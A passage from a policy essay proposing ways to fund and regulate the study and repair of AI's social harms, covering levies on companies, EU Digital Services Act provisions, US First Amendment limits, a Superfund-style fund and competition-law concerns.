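A similar duty for AI could apply to every company above a certain number of users, whatever its product does. The companies would pay for an independent panel survey of people's values and expectations, and give its researchers data on how consenting panel members used their systems. If five companies each had 40 million users in a country and paid 10p per user a year, they would raise £20 million. Surveying 100,000 people twice a year at £50 each would cost £10 million. The other £10 million could fund randomised trials, since a survey alone couldn't show which system had caused a change.

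The EU already has some of the necessary laws. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to large platforms' data. Under its Article 45, if a significant systemic risk concerns several large platforms, the Commission may invite them to draw up a joint code of conduct with specific commitments. Extending these rules to companion apps, assistants and hiring software would require new legislation. In the United States, even reporting duties can conflict with the First Amendment. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. It might be easier to require companies to report data on use than their opinions on content.

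Funds can also pay for repairs. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares Biedscheid's order to the US Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste. That programme makes polluters pay without proof of negligence, and taxes on the chemical and oil industries help pay for cleanup when nobody else can. An AI fund could similarly collect a levy from the whole industry and pay for treatment or school programmes. Such a fund works best for harms with a known remedy, such as depression in teenagers, which therapists can treat. It is less clear what the fund should pay for in a town where people have become less candid. It might support clubs and local newspapers, though the residents should decide.

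Companies that try to solve the problem without a regulator may break competition law. If the town's accountancy firms agree that their agents won't answer clients after six, a competition authority could treat this as a conspiracy to offer a worse service. EU law exempts some agreements that benefit consumers, but this one would mostly benefit the firms' staff. The firms would be safer if the government set the limit, or if the law clearly allowed such agreements under public supervision.
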